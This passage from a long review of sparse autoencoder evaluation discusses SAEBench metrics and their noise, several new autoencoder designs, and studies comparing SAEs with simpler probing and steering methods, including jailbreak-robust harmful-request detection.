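SCR with ten latents deleted does reasonably well in the table, but it scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built the perfect SAE by giving it the 4,096 most common feature directions and their exact strengths. Improving a design's SCR score could therefore move it away from the true features. SCR also depends on the batch size used to train its classifiers, which is an arbitrary choice. Raising the batch size from 16 to 64 examples lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54, in a comparison that included the perfect SAE and some deliberately broken ones.

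Chanin then repeated the test on three altered versions of the synthetic data, in which features fire more often, less often, or with more variable strength. SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. The audit highlights this swing as a failure, but each version had only five trained SAEs and one random seed, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When the perfect and broken SAEs were included, TPP's correlation with MCC was +0.65 to +0.77 on the altered versions, compared with +0.18 on the original data.

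### Should researchers drop SCR and TPP?

The advice seems right for TPP. At the usual settings, its noise is about as large as the differences it is meant to detect, and its scores don't track the ground truth on the main synthetic data. Deleting more latents makes TPP more precise, but its score then falls during training. A possible cause, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the test uses the same classifiers to choose the latents and to measure the damage from deleting them.

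An earlier result had already given reason for caution about TPP. Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs for Pythia-1B and for a copy with random weights, and the trained model's SAEs generally did significantly better, except on TPP. They attributed the exception to the random model's classifiers starting from a much lower accuracy, which may partly explain it.

Whether to use SCR is less clear. With few latents deleted, it is precise enough to separate different designs, and it correlated with the truth about as strongly as probing did. It may still be useful for spotting a bad SAE, but the result for the perfect SAE is a strong reason not to use SCR to choose between good ones.

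If both tests are dropped from the six evaluations, RAVEL is the only remaining one that depends on what latents write to the model, because sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp ignore the decoder. But RAVEL gave an SAE with a near-random decoder as high a score as a trained one.

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable of the six tests and attributes this to two design choices. The benchmark uses 113 datasets, so the peculiarities of any one matter less. It also sets the strength of the classifier's penalty by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data, so the score depends less on one arbitrary setting. The audit doesn't test these choices separately. Chanin also proposes more datasets and more careful classifier training for the other tests.

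### Autointerp depends on the whole procedure

The audit's noise figure for autointerp includes variation from the random choice of latents and from the language model that judges them. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. But every run used the same models and the same kind of text.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed these too. They scored about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the text collection, the passages drawn from it, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. These choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, on both models and all four versions of autointerp that they tried. In the version closest to SAEBench's, where a model judges whether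 a latent fires on a passage, the text collection accounted for 50% of the variation on Apertus-8B and the design for 11%.

Most of this variation is in the scores of individual latents and largely averages out. On Pythia-160M, the mean score in that version stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. This spread of about 0.03 is still enough to reverse a typical comparison between designs. Rankings should therefore use autointerp scores from one fixed procedure rather than combine scores from different papers.

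The results are more worrying for anyone who uses autointerp to select latents, because on most versions of the test, the ten latents that scored highest on one random draw of passages overlapped with the top ten on another draw about as much as chance would predict.

### Which SAEBench conclusions survive?

| Conclusion from 2025 | Standing after the audit |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka has much less absorption | Stands. The audit did not test absorption, and the gap is very large |
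| Matryoshka leads on RAVEL | Uncertain. The test is precise, but a later comparison did not find the lead |
| Matryoshka leads on SCR and TPP | Much weaker as evidence of quality |
| Matryoshka is best or nearly best on one-latent probing | Weak, since small leads are within the noise |
| The 2024 designs are hard to tell apart except on reconstruction | Stands, although noise could be hiding small differences |
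| SCR gets worse as SAEs get wider | Weak, but absorption also gets worse with width |
| TPP is best at an L0 above 400 | Probably says little about which L0 to use |

The smallest reliable difference applies to comparisons between two single scores. A lead that holds across several values of L0 is stronger evidence than a single comparison, so noise alone doesn't invalidate the 2025 results. For example, Matryoshka's lead of 30 to 40% on SCR is probably too large to be noise, though it's unclear what a higher SCR score means.

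Shi and colleagues discuss the audit in their September 2026 survey and conclude that absorption and RAVEL still favour Matryoshka. Later evidence on RAVEL is less clear. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that, at width 65,536, the best BatchTopK setting averaged 0.745 on RAVEL over five training runs and the best Matryoshka setting averaged 0.737. At width 131,072, the averages were 0.751 and 0.739. These SAEs used a tenth as much training data as those in the 2025 study and scaled the activations differently, so this isn't a strict replication. But the results do suggest that Matryoshka's advantage on RAVEL depends on how researchers train the SAEs, which leaves absorption as the best supported of its five wins.

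Shi and colleagues also argue more generally that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The tests Chanin keeps include autointerp, RAVEL and one-latent probing, the same three on which SAEs with partly frozen weights scored close to fully trained ones.

### The audit's own limits

The audit has some of the weaknesses it identifies in other work. Its training test used one layer of one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and its comparison of BatchTopK with Matryoshka used a single training run per SAE. Each Matryoshka variant had three runs, the minimum for splitting up the variation, so the percentages are rough. The noise test had five repeats, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The case against SCR and TPP depends heavily on one synthetic dataset, which Chanin helped to design and which may not resemble a real model's activations.

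The exact thresholds, and the order of the metrics in the middle of the list, could change with more data. But TPP is still unreliable at its usual settings, where the noise was large on most of the SAEs tested.

### Practice since May 2026

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEBench as the standard suite. Researchers still treat it that way, and only some have changed how they use SCR and TPP. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October) reports sae-probes and RAVEL results, with spreads over several training runs. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (June 2026) finds differences of up to 0.3 percentage points in probing accuracy and sensibly treats them as noise.

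Other papers have continued to use SCR and TPP. In June, Gerasimov and colleagues reported modest falls in both scores for an SAE assembled from latents that recur across training runs. In August, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) stated that a higher TPP score means a better SAE. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used both tests, deleting between 2 and 100 latents, to study models trained on their own output.

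## How strong is the evidence for the newest designs?

Papers on new designs from late 2025 and 2026 usually report better scores than their baselines, but few of the gains both exceed the noise and come from a well-matched comparison. Six designs show the range of changes being tried. SoftSAE changes how many latents an input can use. AbsTopK and the sign-aware gated SAE allow negative coefficients. OrtSAE and masked regularisation change the training objective, and the matched filter SAE changes the space the latents operate in.

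### A learned number of active latents

TopK gives every token the same number of latents. SoftSAE, from Stępień and colleagues, predicts a suitable number from the activation:

$$\hat{k} = k_{\max}\, S\big(\mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)$$

Here MLP is a small network trained with the SAE, $S$ maps the MLP's output to between 0 and 1, and $k_{\max}$ is twice the target average.

Picking exactly $\hat{k}$ latents is an abrupt step that would give the small network no gradient, so for most of training SoftSAE gives the latents weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $\hat{k}$, and multiplies each coefficient by its weight. A penalty keeps the average $\hat{k}$ near the target. In the last phase, SoftSAE freezes the small network and switches to ordinary TopK selection, because the SAE could otherwise encode information in latents whose weights are tiny but not zero.

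On images, the predictions look fairly sensible. The highest are mostly for pictures with text or several objects, and the lowest are for a single object on a plain background, often a bird. But covering part of a picture with a black rectangle lowered the prediction less than smoothing the same content away, so the network seems to treat sharp edges as content. These examples can't establish the paper's conclusion that SoftSAE selects the right number of features for each concept. Testing that would require data with a known number of features, such as SynthSAEBench.

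### Latents with two signs

*AbsTopK* keeps the $k$ pre-activations that are furthest from zero, whatever their sign:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The AbsTopK rule follows from the proximal formula for TopK when coefficients can be negative. With pre-activations (3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.7) and $k = 4$, TopK keeps 0.4 as its fourth value, while AbsTopK keeps −0.7 because its absolute value is larger. AbsTopK is meant to let one latent represent a pair of opposites, and the paper shows a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

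Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, add a sign to the gated design. In the version they recommend, each latent measures $t_i = d_i \cdot (x - b_D)$ and computes a gate value $g_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i$. Its coefficient is

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i t_i + m_i) & \text{if } g_i > \theta_i \\ -\mathrm{ReLU}(-r_i t_i + m_i) & \text{if } g_i < -\theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

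where $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$, $r_i$, $m_i$ and $\theta_i$ are learned numbers. As in the original gated SAE, the threshold decides whether the latent fires without reducing its strength.

Neither rule requires the two sides of a latent to have opposite meanings. If two features never occur together and their directions have cosine similarity $c$, sharing one signed latent loses a fraction $(1+c)/2$ of their squared length. The loss is zero for exactly opposite directions and one half for directions at right angles. Training may still result in a shared latent when there is some loss, because sharing saves a latent.

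Wieciech and colleagues tested this with a blinded audit. Two language models read passages from the positive and negative sides of 150 sign-aware latents and judged how the sides were related. The judges reached a consensus on 135 latents, of which only two had clearly opposite sides. About 64% had unrelated sides, close to the rates for random pairings (65%) and AbsTopK latents (59%). The judges agreed only moderately, but the man-woman latent looks like an exception. Signed latents save space, but a reader usually has to learn two unrelated meanings for each one.

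Pushing a signed latent up and pushing it down had nearly opposite effects on the language model's next-token predictions, with an average score of 0.83, where 1 means exactly opposite. Random directions scored below zero. A signed latent may therefore be useful for steering even when nobody can say what it represents.

### Penalising overlap and masking text

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise latents whose directions are too similar. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty that is easy to write down. For decoder directions of length one, and leaving out a constant, its loss is

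$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

The parent-child example shows why this should reduce absorption. Separate latents point along $p$ and $c$, which are at right angles, so they incur no penalty. The absorbing pair points along $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, whose inner product is 0.71, so it adds $\lambda/2$ to the loss. But a model's real features may overlap. If "apple" and "pear" both contain some of the "fruit" direction, the penalty pushes their latents away from the correct directions.

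An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs to compare. *OrtSAE* uses a procedure whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of latents.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* leaves the SAE and its loss alone and changes the training text. Before the language model reads a passage, each token $t_i$ may turn into an ellipsis:

$$t_i' = \begin{cases} \text{“…”} & \text{with probability } 0.3 \\ t_i & \text{with probability } 0.7 \end{cases}$$

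The SAE then trains on the resulting activations. Things that usually appear together now sometimes appear apart, which should reduce the benefit of merging them. This argument applies to neighbouring words but not to the first-letter test of absorption, because "short" starts with S whatever surrounds it, and masking the word also removes its first letter. If masking helps on that test, it probably does so in some other way.

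### Coding a reshaped activation

The matched filter SAE, from Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, first passes the activation through a learned linear map. It then uses the same direction $d_j$, of length one, both to detect a latent and to reconstruct:

$$v = W_1 x + b_1, \qquad z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_j \cdot v) \ \text{ for the top } k, \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 \sum_j z_j d_j + b_2$$

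A matched filter detects a known signal by comparing the input with a copy of that signal. It works best when the noise is equally strong in every direction, and the extra map $W_1$ can learn to reshape the activations to meet that condition. $W_1$ would make no difference in an ordinary TopK SAE, where the encoder and decoder directions are independent.

The design also has fewer weights than TopK, about 48 million compared with 75 million at a width of 16,384 on Gemma-2-2B. A second version, called "live", first removes the activation directions that have little average effect on the model's final layer, keeping 1,536 of 2,304.

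### The comparisons behind the claims

The table shows how closely five of the designs matched their baselines.

| Design | Baselines | Width | L0 | Training tokens | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftSAE | TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | Equal | Equal targets, actual values within about 10% | Equal number of steps | None reported |
| AbsTopK | TopK, JumpReLU | Equal | Equal for TopK, unclear for JumpReLU | About 123 million each | None reported |
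| Sign-aware gated | Gated, AbsTopK | Equal, and half the baseline's | Gated interpolated to 64, AbsTopK set to 64 | About 58 million each | Three |
| Masked regularisation | The same Matryoshka SAE without masking | Equal | Equal targets | 500 million each | None reported |
| Matched filter | TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Equal | Equal for TopK, nearest available for JumpReLU | 28.7 million, against 30 million or more | None reported |

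Only the sign-aware study repeated its training runs. The masking study has the cleanest comparison, since its two SAEs differ only in the masked text.

The next table compares the main claims with the noise thresholds from Chanin's audit. The upper value for RAVEL comes from the repeated training runs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. The threshold for the sign-aware SAE comes from the three runs in its own study.

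| Claim | Margin | Noise threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftSAE has less absorption than Matryoshka at high L0 | 0.029 against 0.110 at a target of 320 | Not measured | Cannot be judged |
| AbsTopK beats TopK on sparse probing | −0.04 to +0.06 | 0.012 to 0.035 | Mixed |
| AbsTopK beats TopK on RAVEL | −0.03 to +0.09 | 0.004 for scoring noise, up to 0.035 between training runs | One of eight clears the upper value |
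| AbsTopK beats TopK on SCR | +0.04 to +0.09 | 0.031 with ten deletions | Clears it, on a doubtful test |
| Sign-aware SAE has fewer dead latents than a gated SAE twice as wide | 35 to 82 percentage points | Much smaller | Clears it |
| Sign-aware SAE matches that gated SAE on explained variance | −0.008 to +0.022 | 0.001 to 0.014 | Clearly better at two sites, clearly worse at two |
| OrtSAE reduces absorption | 65% | Not measured | Probably too large to be noise |
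| OrtSAE improves SCR | 6% | 0.031 with ten deletions | Cannot be judged |
| Masking reduces absorption on Gemma-2-2B | −1.6 to +3.8 points | Not measured | Cannot be judged |
| Masking improves sparse probing | −1.0 to +4.0 points | 1.2 to 3.5 points | One of eight clears the upper value |

Support for SoftSAE's claim depends heavily on the target L0. At targets from 20 to 160, SoftSAE had about 3 to 10 times as much absorption as Matryoshka, and it scored lower than Matryoshka on SCR at all five targets. SoftSAE had less absorption at 320, but this may be partly due to a bad baseline run, since Matryoshka's absorption jumped from 0.004 at a target of 160 to 0.110 at 320. SoftSAE had less absorption than BatchTopK at every target, but slightly lower explained variance.

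AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, covering six tests on two layers of each of four models. That is a good record, though the paper's text describes AbsTopK as winning on every task. It was most consistent on SCR and TPP, where it came first every time. But both tests delete a fixed number of latents, and one signed latent can replace two ordinary ones, so deleting 20 signed latents may remove as much as deleting 40 from a TopK SAE. The paper has no TopK baseline with twice the width and twice the deletions, which is needed to separate this effect from better latents.

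The sign-aware study used a wider baseline, but on Pythia-1B's MLP output, 74% of the gated SAE's 32,768 latents were dead, which left about 8,600. The sign-aware SAE was half as wide but had more than 16,000 live latents. It reconstructed that output better under the study's training recipe, but a gated SAE with fewer dead latents might close the gap. Wieciech and colleagues also tuned the sign-aware SAE's starting thresholds separately for each site. They disclose this, and they also report that a full-width version collapsed on one site in all three runs. In the same study, AbsTopK had no dead latents on that MLP output but explained less variance than the gated SAE (0.67 against 0.71), so allowing negative coefficients doesn't guarantee an improvement.

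For OrtSAE, Korznikov and colleagues also report 9% more distinct features and 15% less composition, in which independent features merge into one latent. Their most convincing result is the 65% fall in absorption. Matryoshka reduced absorption by about 90% in its original comparison, though the two figures come from different experiments. The 6% gain in SCR is hard to interpret because it could be relative or absolute. A relative gain of 6% on a score of 0.20 is only 0.012, well below the threshold, while a gain of six percentage points would exceed it.

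The masking paper describes its gains as consistent, but on Gemma-2-2B masking lowered the probing score at three of the four L0 values. It raised the score by 4.0 points at the fourth, an L0 of 40, where the unmasked SAE had its lowest score. The results on Pythia-160M are better, with less absorption at every L0. Probes also improved on eight datasets that differed from their training data, by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, at the one L0 tested. These results justify repeating the experiment with several seeds, which would be easy because masking needs no new architecture.

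### The matched filter SAE in detail

The matched filter SAE, from October 2026, is the newest of the six, and the evidence for it is stronger in some ways than the table suggests. Noroozi and colleagues trained it on 28.7 million tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared it with SAEBench's TopK SAEs of the same width and L0, using a checkpoint from about 30 million tokens into training and the final one from 300 million. They also compared it with the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs nearest in L0.

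On SAEBench's sparse probing test, the new SAE beat all these baselines at two layers and two sparsity levels, using classifiers with 1 to 32 latents. The final TopK checkpoint had seen ten times as much data, so undertrained baselines can't explain the gap. Removing the learned linear maps made the new SAE clearly worse, which is good evidence that they contribute to the result.

The size of the gain is harder to assess because the paper shows the probing results only as curves. A gap of 0.02 would be within the noise for probes that use one latent but outside it for probes that use five. The panels agree, which makes a fluke less likely. But within a panel, the results for different numbers of latents all come from the same trained SAE, so a lucky training run would raise them all.

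The gains on sae-probes were marginal. Scoring noise on that test is very low, so even a gain of 0.005 could be real, but it would be weak evidence for the design unless it exceeded the variation between training runs. At a width of 32,768 and an L0 of 40, an existing Matryoshka SAE matched the new SAE at layer 12 and beat it at layer 20. This comparison is in an appendix because no Matryoshka SAE was available at the main width. It weakens the claim that the new SAE beats the state of the art, especially because sae-probes is the more reliable of the two tests.

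Another experiment in the paper suggests why the two tests disagree. Noroozi and colleagues probed the raw activations, without an SAE, after removing the directions that had little effect on the output. This improved scores on SAEBench's test at both layers but made little difference on sae-probes. Removing directions can't add information, only make existing information easier to read from a few coordinates, and the advantage seems to depend on which concepts the test includes. The same effect could explain some of the matched filter SAE's gain on SAEBench.

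The paper's claim about SAEBench also rests on only one of the suite's eight tests, sparse probing. That test doesn't use the decoder, although this design is most distinctive in how it links the encoder and decoder. The RAVEL and absorption tests would be more informative and would take a few hours to run on the trained SAEs.

### Why new designs keep coming

Testing a new design takes little compute. Noroozi and colleagues needed fewer than 30 million tokens per SAE, and Stępień and colleagues trained each of their Gemma-2-2B SAEs in about six hours on one GPU. A researcher can therefore test many ideas in a month and publish the one that works best.

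A design can also look good on many different measures. No SAEBench test of latent quality appears in all six papers. The SoftSAE paper uses absorption, splitting, SCR and TPP, while the sign-aware study measures dead latents and reconstruction and adds its own audit. Each choice is defensible, and Wieciech and colleagues explain that they avoided SCR and TPP because of the doubts about their reliability. But because the tests differ, readers can't rank the six designs against one another.

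A bad score on one metric doesn't eliminate a design. If an SAE scores poorly on absorption, its designers can cite its better reconstruction, and nobody can prove that absorption matters more. If the field had one trusted test, researchers would probably have quickly dropped most of these variants or made them standard.

### Can small gains add up?

Machine learning often advances through small improvements, so a gain of only one point isn't a reason to dismiss a design. Chanin accepts this, provided that the metrics rank SAEs reliably. If they don't, researchers build on changes that only look better and overlook some real improvements.

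Noise alone slows this process but doesn't stop it. Suppose half of all proposed changes raise an SAE's true one-latent probing score by 0.01, the other half lower it by 0.01, and researchers keep whichever SAE scores higher in a single run. With the audit's standard deviation of 0.009, they choose correctly about 78% of the time and make about 57% as much progress per proposal as they would with a perfect test. Averaging five scores for each SAE would raise their accuracy to about 96%.

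A biased metric is worse than a noisy one because repeating the test doesn't correct the bias. If a test rewards deleting two features at once, every round of selection favors designs that do so.

Small gains add up only if researchers combine them, as some have. Masked regularisation builds on Matryoshka, and Gemma Scope 2 joined JumpReLU to the Matryoshka loss. But SoftSAE, AbsTopK and the matched filter SAE are three separate changes to TopK, and their papers don't test whether the benefits remain when the changes are combined. The argument that small gains add up is a good reason to keep trying new designs, but it only weakly supports accepting any particular one from a single run.

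### A fair comparison

A convincing test of a new design would work as follows:

1. Choose the main metric and the range of L0 before training, and include at least one metric that depends on the decoder.
2. Train the new design and its baselines at the same width, on the same tokens in the same order, with equal effort spent on tuning. BatchTopK and Matryoshka should both be among the baselines. A signed design also needs an unsigned baseline of twice the width.
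3. Sweep L0, for example over 20, 40, 80 and 160, and compare designs at the L0 measured on ordinary text instead of the target.
4. Repeat every run with several seeds, since the seed alone changes many of the latents, as Paulo and Belrose found.
5. Add SAEs with frozen parts, to show how much of the score depends on learning, and a dense baseline that applies the same classifier to raw activations.
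6. Publish the scores as numbers, with their spread, for every test and every L0.

The procedure needs a modest amount of compute. Comparing SoftSAE with one baseline at four values of L0 and five seeds would take 40 training runs. At the speeds that Stępień and colleagues report, these would take about 170 hours on a single GPU. Scoring each SAE on the full SAEBench suite would add about 80 hours, not counting the frozen baselines.

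## Do higher-ranked autoencoders do better on practical tasks?

Only a few studies have compared SAE designs at detecting, steering or locating a concept that researchers had chosen in advance, and they found small or uncertain differences. Since 2025, simpler methods have usually beaten SAEs at these tasks. Those results don't show whether newer SAEs are better than older ones, because even the best SAE design might lose to a simple classifier.

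### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect concepts in the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. These datasets later became the sae-probes benchmark.

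The SAE probes in this study use the activation at the last token of a text. They select latents the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing, but use 16 or 128 of them. The study compared them with five methods that use raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the one that did best on the test data will overstate how good SAEs are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

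1. Train every available method on a dataset.
2. Choose the method with the highest AUC on separate validation data.
3. Measure the AUC of that method on the test data.
4. Do this once with SAE probes among the options and once without them.

Adding another method to choose from can lower the test score when the choice is based on validation scores. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The SAE probe would be chosen, and the test score would be 0.02 lower than if logistic regression had been the only option.

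With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. A short list of meaningful components should help most when labels are few or unreliable, so the researchers then tried four harder settings.

| Setting | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain |
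| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Translated text, altered names or harder examples, on eight datasets | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

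In one failure under distribution shift, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences (AUC 0.99) had an AUC of 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic description mentioned living rooms and parlours but did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

These results seem to conflict with a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the probe on raw activations use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to, which means that much of the apparent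 advantage had come from using more of the text.

### Eight designs on the same datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs: gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing, Matryoshka and two versions of ReLU. They used the SAEs of width 16,000 that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and compared each design at the L0 where it did best. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the spread in the data was considerably larger than the improvement.

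This is the study's most important result for ranking SAEs. The 2024 designs clearly improved on ReLU in reconstruction, so if reconstruction were a good guide to probing, they should have done better at probing too. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers ordered the designs by release date rather than reconstruction error, and the newest design, Matryoshka, reconstructs slightly worse than its immediate predecessors. It is also weak evidence against a small gain, because eight designs are few for detecting a trend and the datasets, which range from trivial to very hard, add a lot of variation. Comparing the designs on each dataset separately would remove much of that variation.

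L0 had a clearer effect than SAE design. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, probes built on those with a higher L0 tended to perform better, while width hardly mattered. The sparsity-fidelity frontier, by contrast, favors a low L0.

In October 2026, Noroozi and colleagues wrote that improved SAEs, including their own matched filter design, "have addressed these objections" to SAE probing, but their experiments don't establish this. The objection was that SAE probes perform worse than a classifier that can use the whole activation. Noroozi and colleagues instead limited both probes to the same small number of inputs, at most 32 SAE latents or 32 coordinates of the raw activation. They also ran the 113 datasets only under standard conditions, without scarce data, noise or distribution shift. Even under those conditions, their gains were marginal, which they describe as consistent with the 2025 finding.

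### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 prompts and used four jailbreaks. The main test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources and used two jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The researchers also included harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request to put the text into capitals.

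The researchers expected a probe with only a few latents to generalise better than a linear probe on the full activation, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe generalised better. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, it had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and over 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but slightly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

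Some of the gap arose because the training data for Gemma Scope's SAEs did not include the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such responses improved the probes significantly but did not close the gap. Another part came from reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the drop on the unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

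Reconstruction therefore matters for this task, but it would be hard to tell how from the usual averages. An SAE can reproduce nearly everything a probe needs on ordinary prompts and still lose information that helps with unusual ones. A small improvement in explained variance might or might not restore that information.

The linear probe was already almost perfect on this task, so SAEs could at best match it. Their failure to do so is less damaging than a loss on a task with room for improvement, although a technique that finds a model's concepts should arguably have matched a simple probe.

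### DeepMind's decision

The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and work on other topics, including what fine-tuning changes in a model and how to interpret models trained to deceive. The jailbreak test was only part of the reason. Other groups had reported failures on probing, steering and unlearning, and the clearest successes involved fairly narrow tasks. One team member said in the comments that faults such as absorption and missing features had also contributed.

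Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating unexplained behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later the same year. But Smith and colleagues recommended much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more work on specific faults. They cited Matryoshka as an encouraging example because it reduced absorption, even though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

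The results support this advice better than they support a general retreat from SAEs. The experiments mostly compared existing public SAEs with other methods, so they provide little evidence of how much a better design could achieve. They do show that years of progress on reconstruction had not produced an obvious advantage on the tasks people tried.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts at each of four locations in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept, which were used to train the supervised methods and to test detection. The 144 labelled examples that the supervised methods had for each concept cost less than a cent.

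In the steering test, each method tried to make the model bring a concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. If the three scores are $C$, $I$ and $F$, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero.

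| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which the study introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

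The lowest score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1. Since SAE-steered answers averaged 0.165, at most about one in six scored above zero, while at least 45% of prompted answers did.

Poor descriptions explain most of the SAEs' failure at detection. Choosing the latent using labelled examples instead of its description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. But a classifier that only counts words scored nearly as high, so many of these concepts are easy to spot from vocabulary.

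Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. A latent that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily push the model towards it. The linear probe had the same problem, since it was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAE. Prompting also has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but difference in means beat SAEs without that advantage.

AxBench can't rank SAE designs, since every SAE in it was a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope.

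### Better latents or better autoencoders?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They suspected that AxBench had tested SAEs with bad labels, so they replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each of 11 forums, they looked for latents that fired on many of the tokens in posts with a certain tag and few of the tokens in other posts. They removed latents with little measured effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

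With these pairs, steering on Gemma-2-9B scored about as well as LoRA in several forums and far above the SAE scores in AxBench, but still below prompting. One of the two layers was not used to develop the method, so tuning is less likely to explain the result.

The comparison with LoRA is indirect because the LoRA scores come from AxBench, which used other concepts and layers. The new tags also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. AxBench starts with a concept and tests ways to steer towards it, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched an SAE with 131,000 latents for concepts on which steering was likely to work. Their results show that some latents steer well, which AxBench had made doubtful, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a user needs.

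The finding most relevant to rankings is that very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, steered about as well as those with a higher L0. Removing the check on a latent's effect on the output also made only a modest difference.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared designs more directly. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three language models, and measured each SAE's autointerp score and its steering performance on AxBench. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.30 across all 90 SAEs, which means that in a pair of SAEs, the one with the higher autointerp score was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and there was no reliable relationship at an L0 above 500.

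They then tried to pick latents that steer well, using the model's confidence in its next token. If $p$ is the probability of each possible token, they averaged over the $k$ most likely ones:

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

For each latent, they amplified the coefficient and measured how much $C_k$ changed. They kept latents that caused a large change in either direction. The table compares this method with no selection and with an earlier method, the output score, which favours latents whose effects on the output match what they represent.

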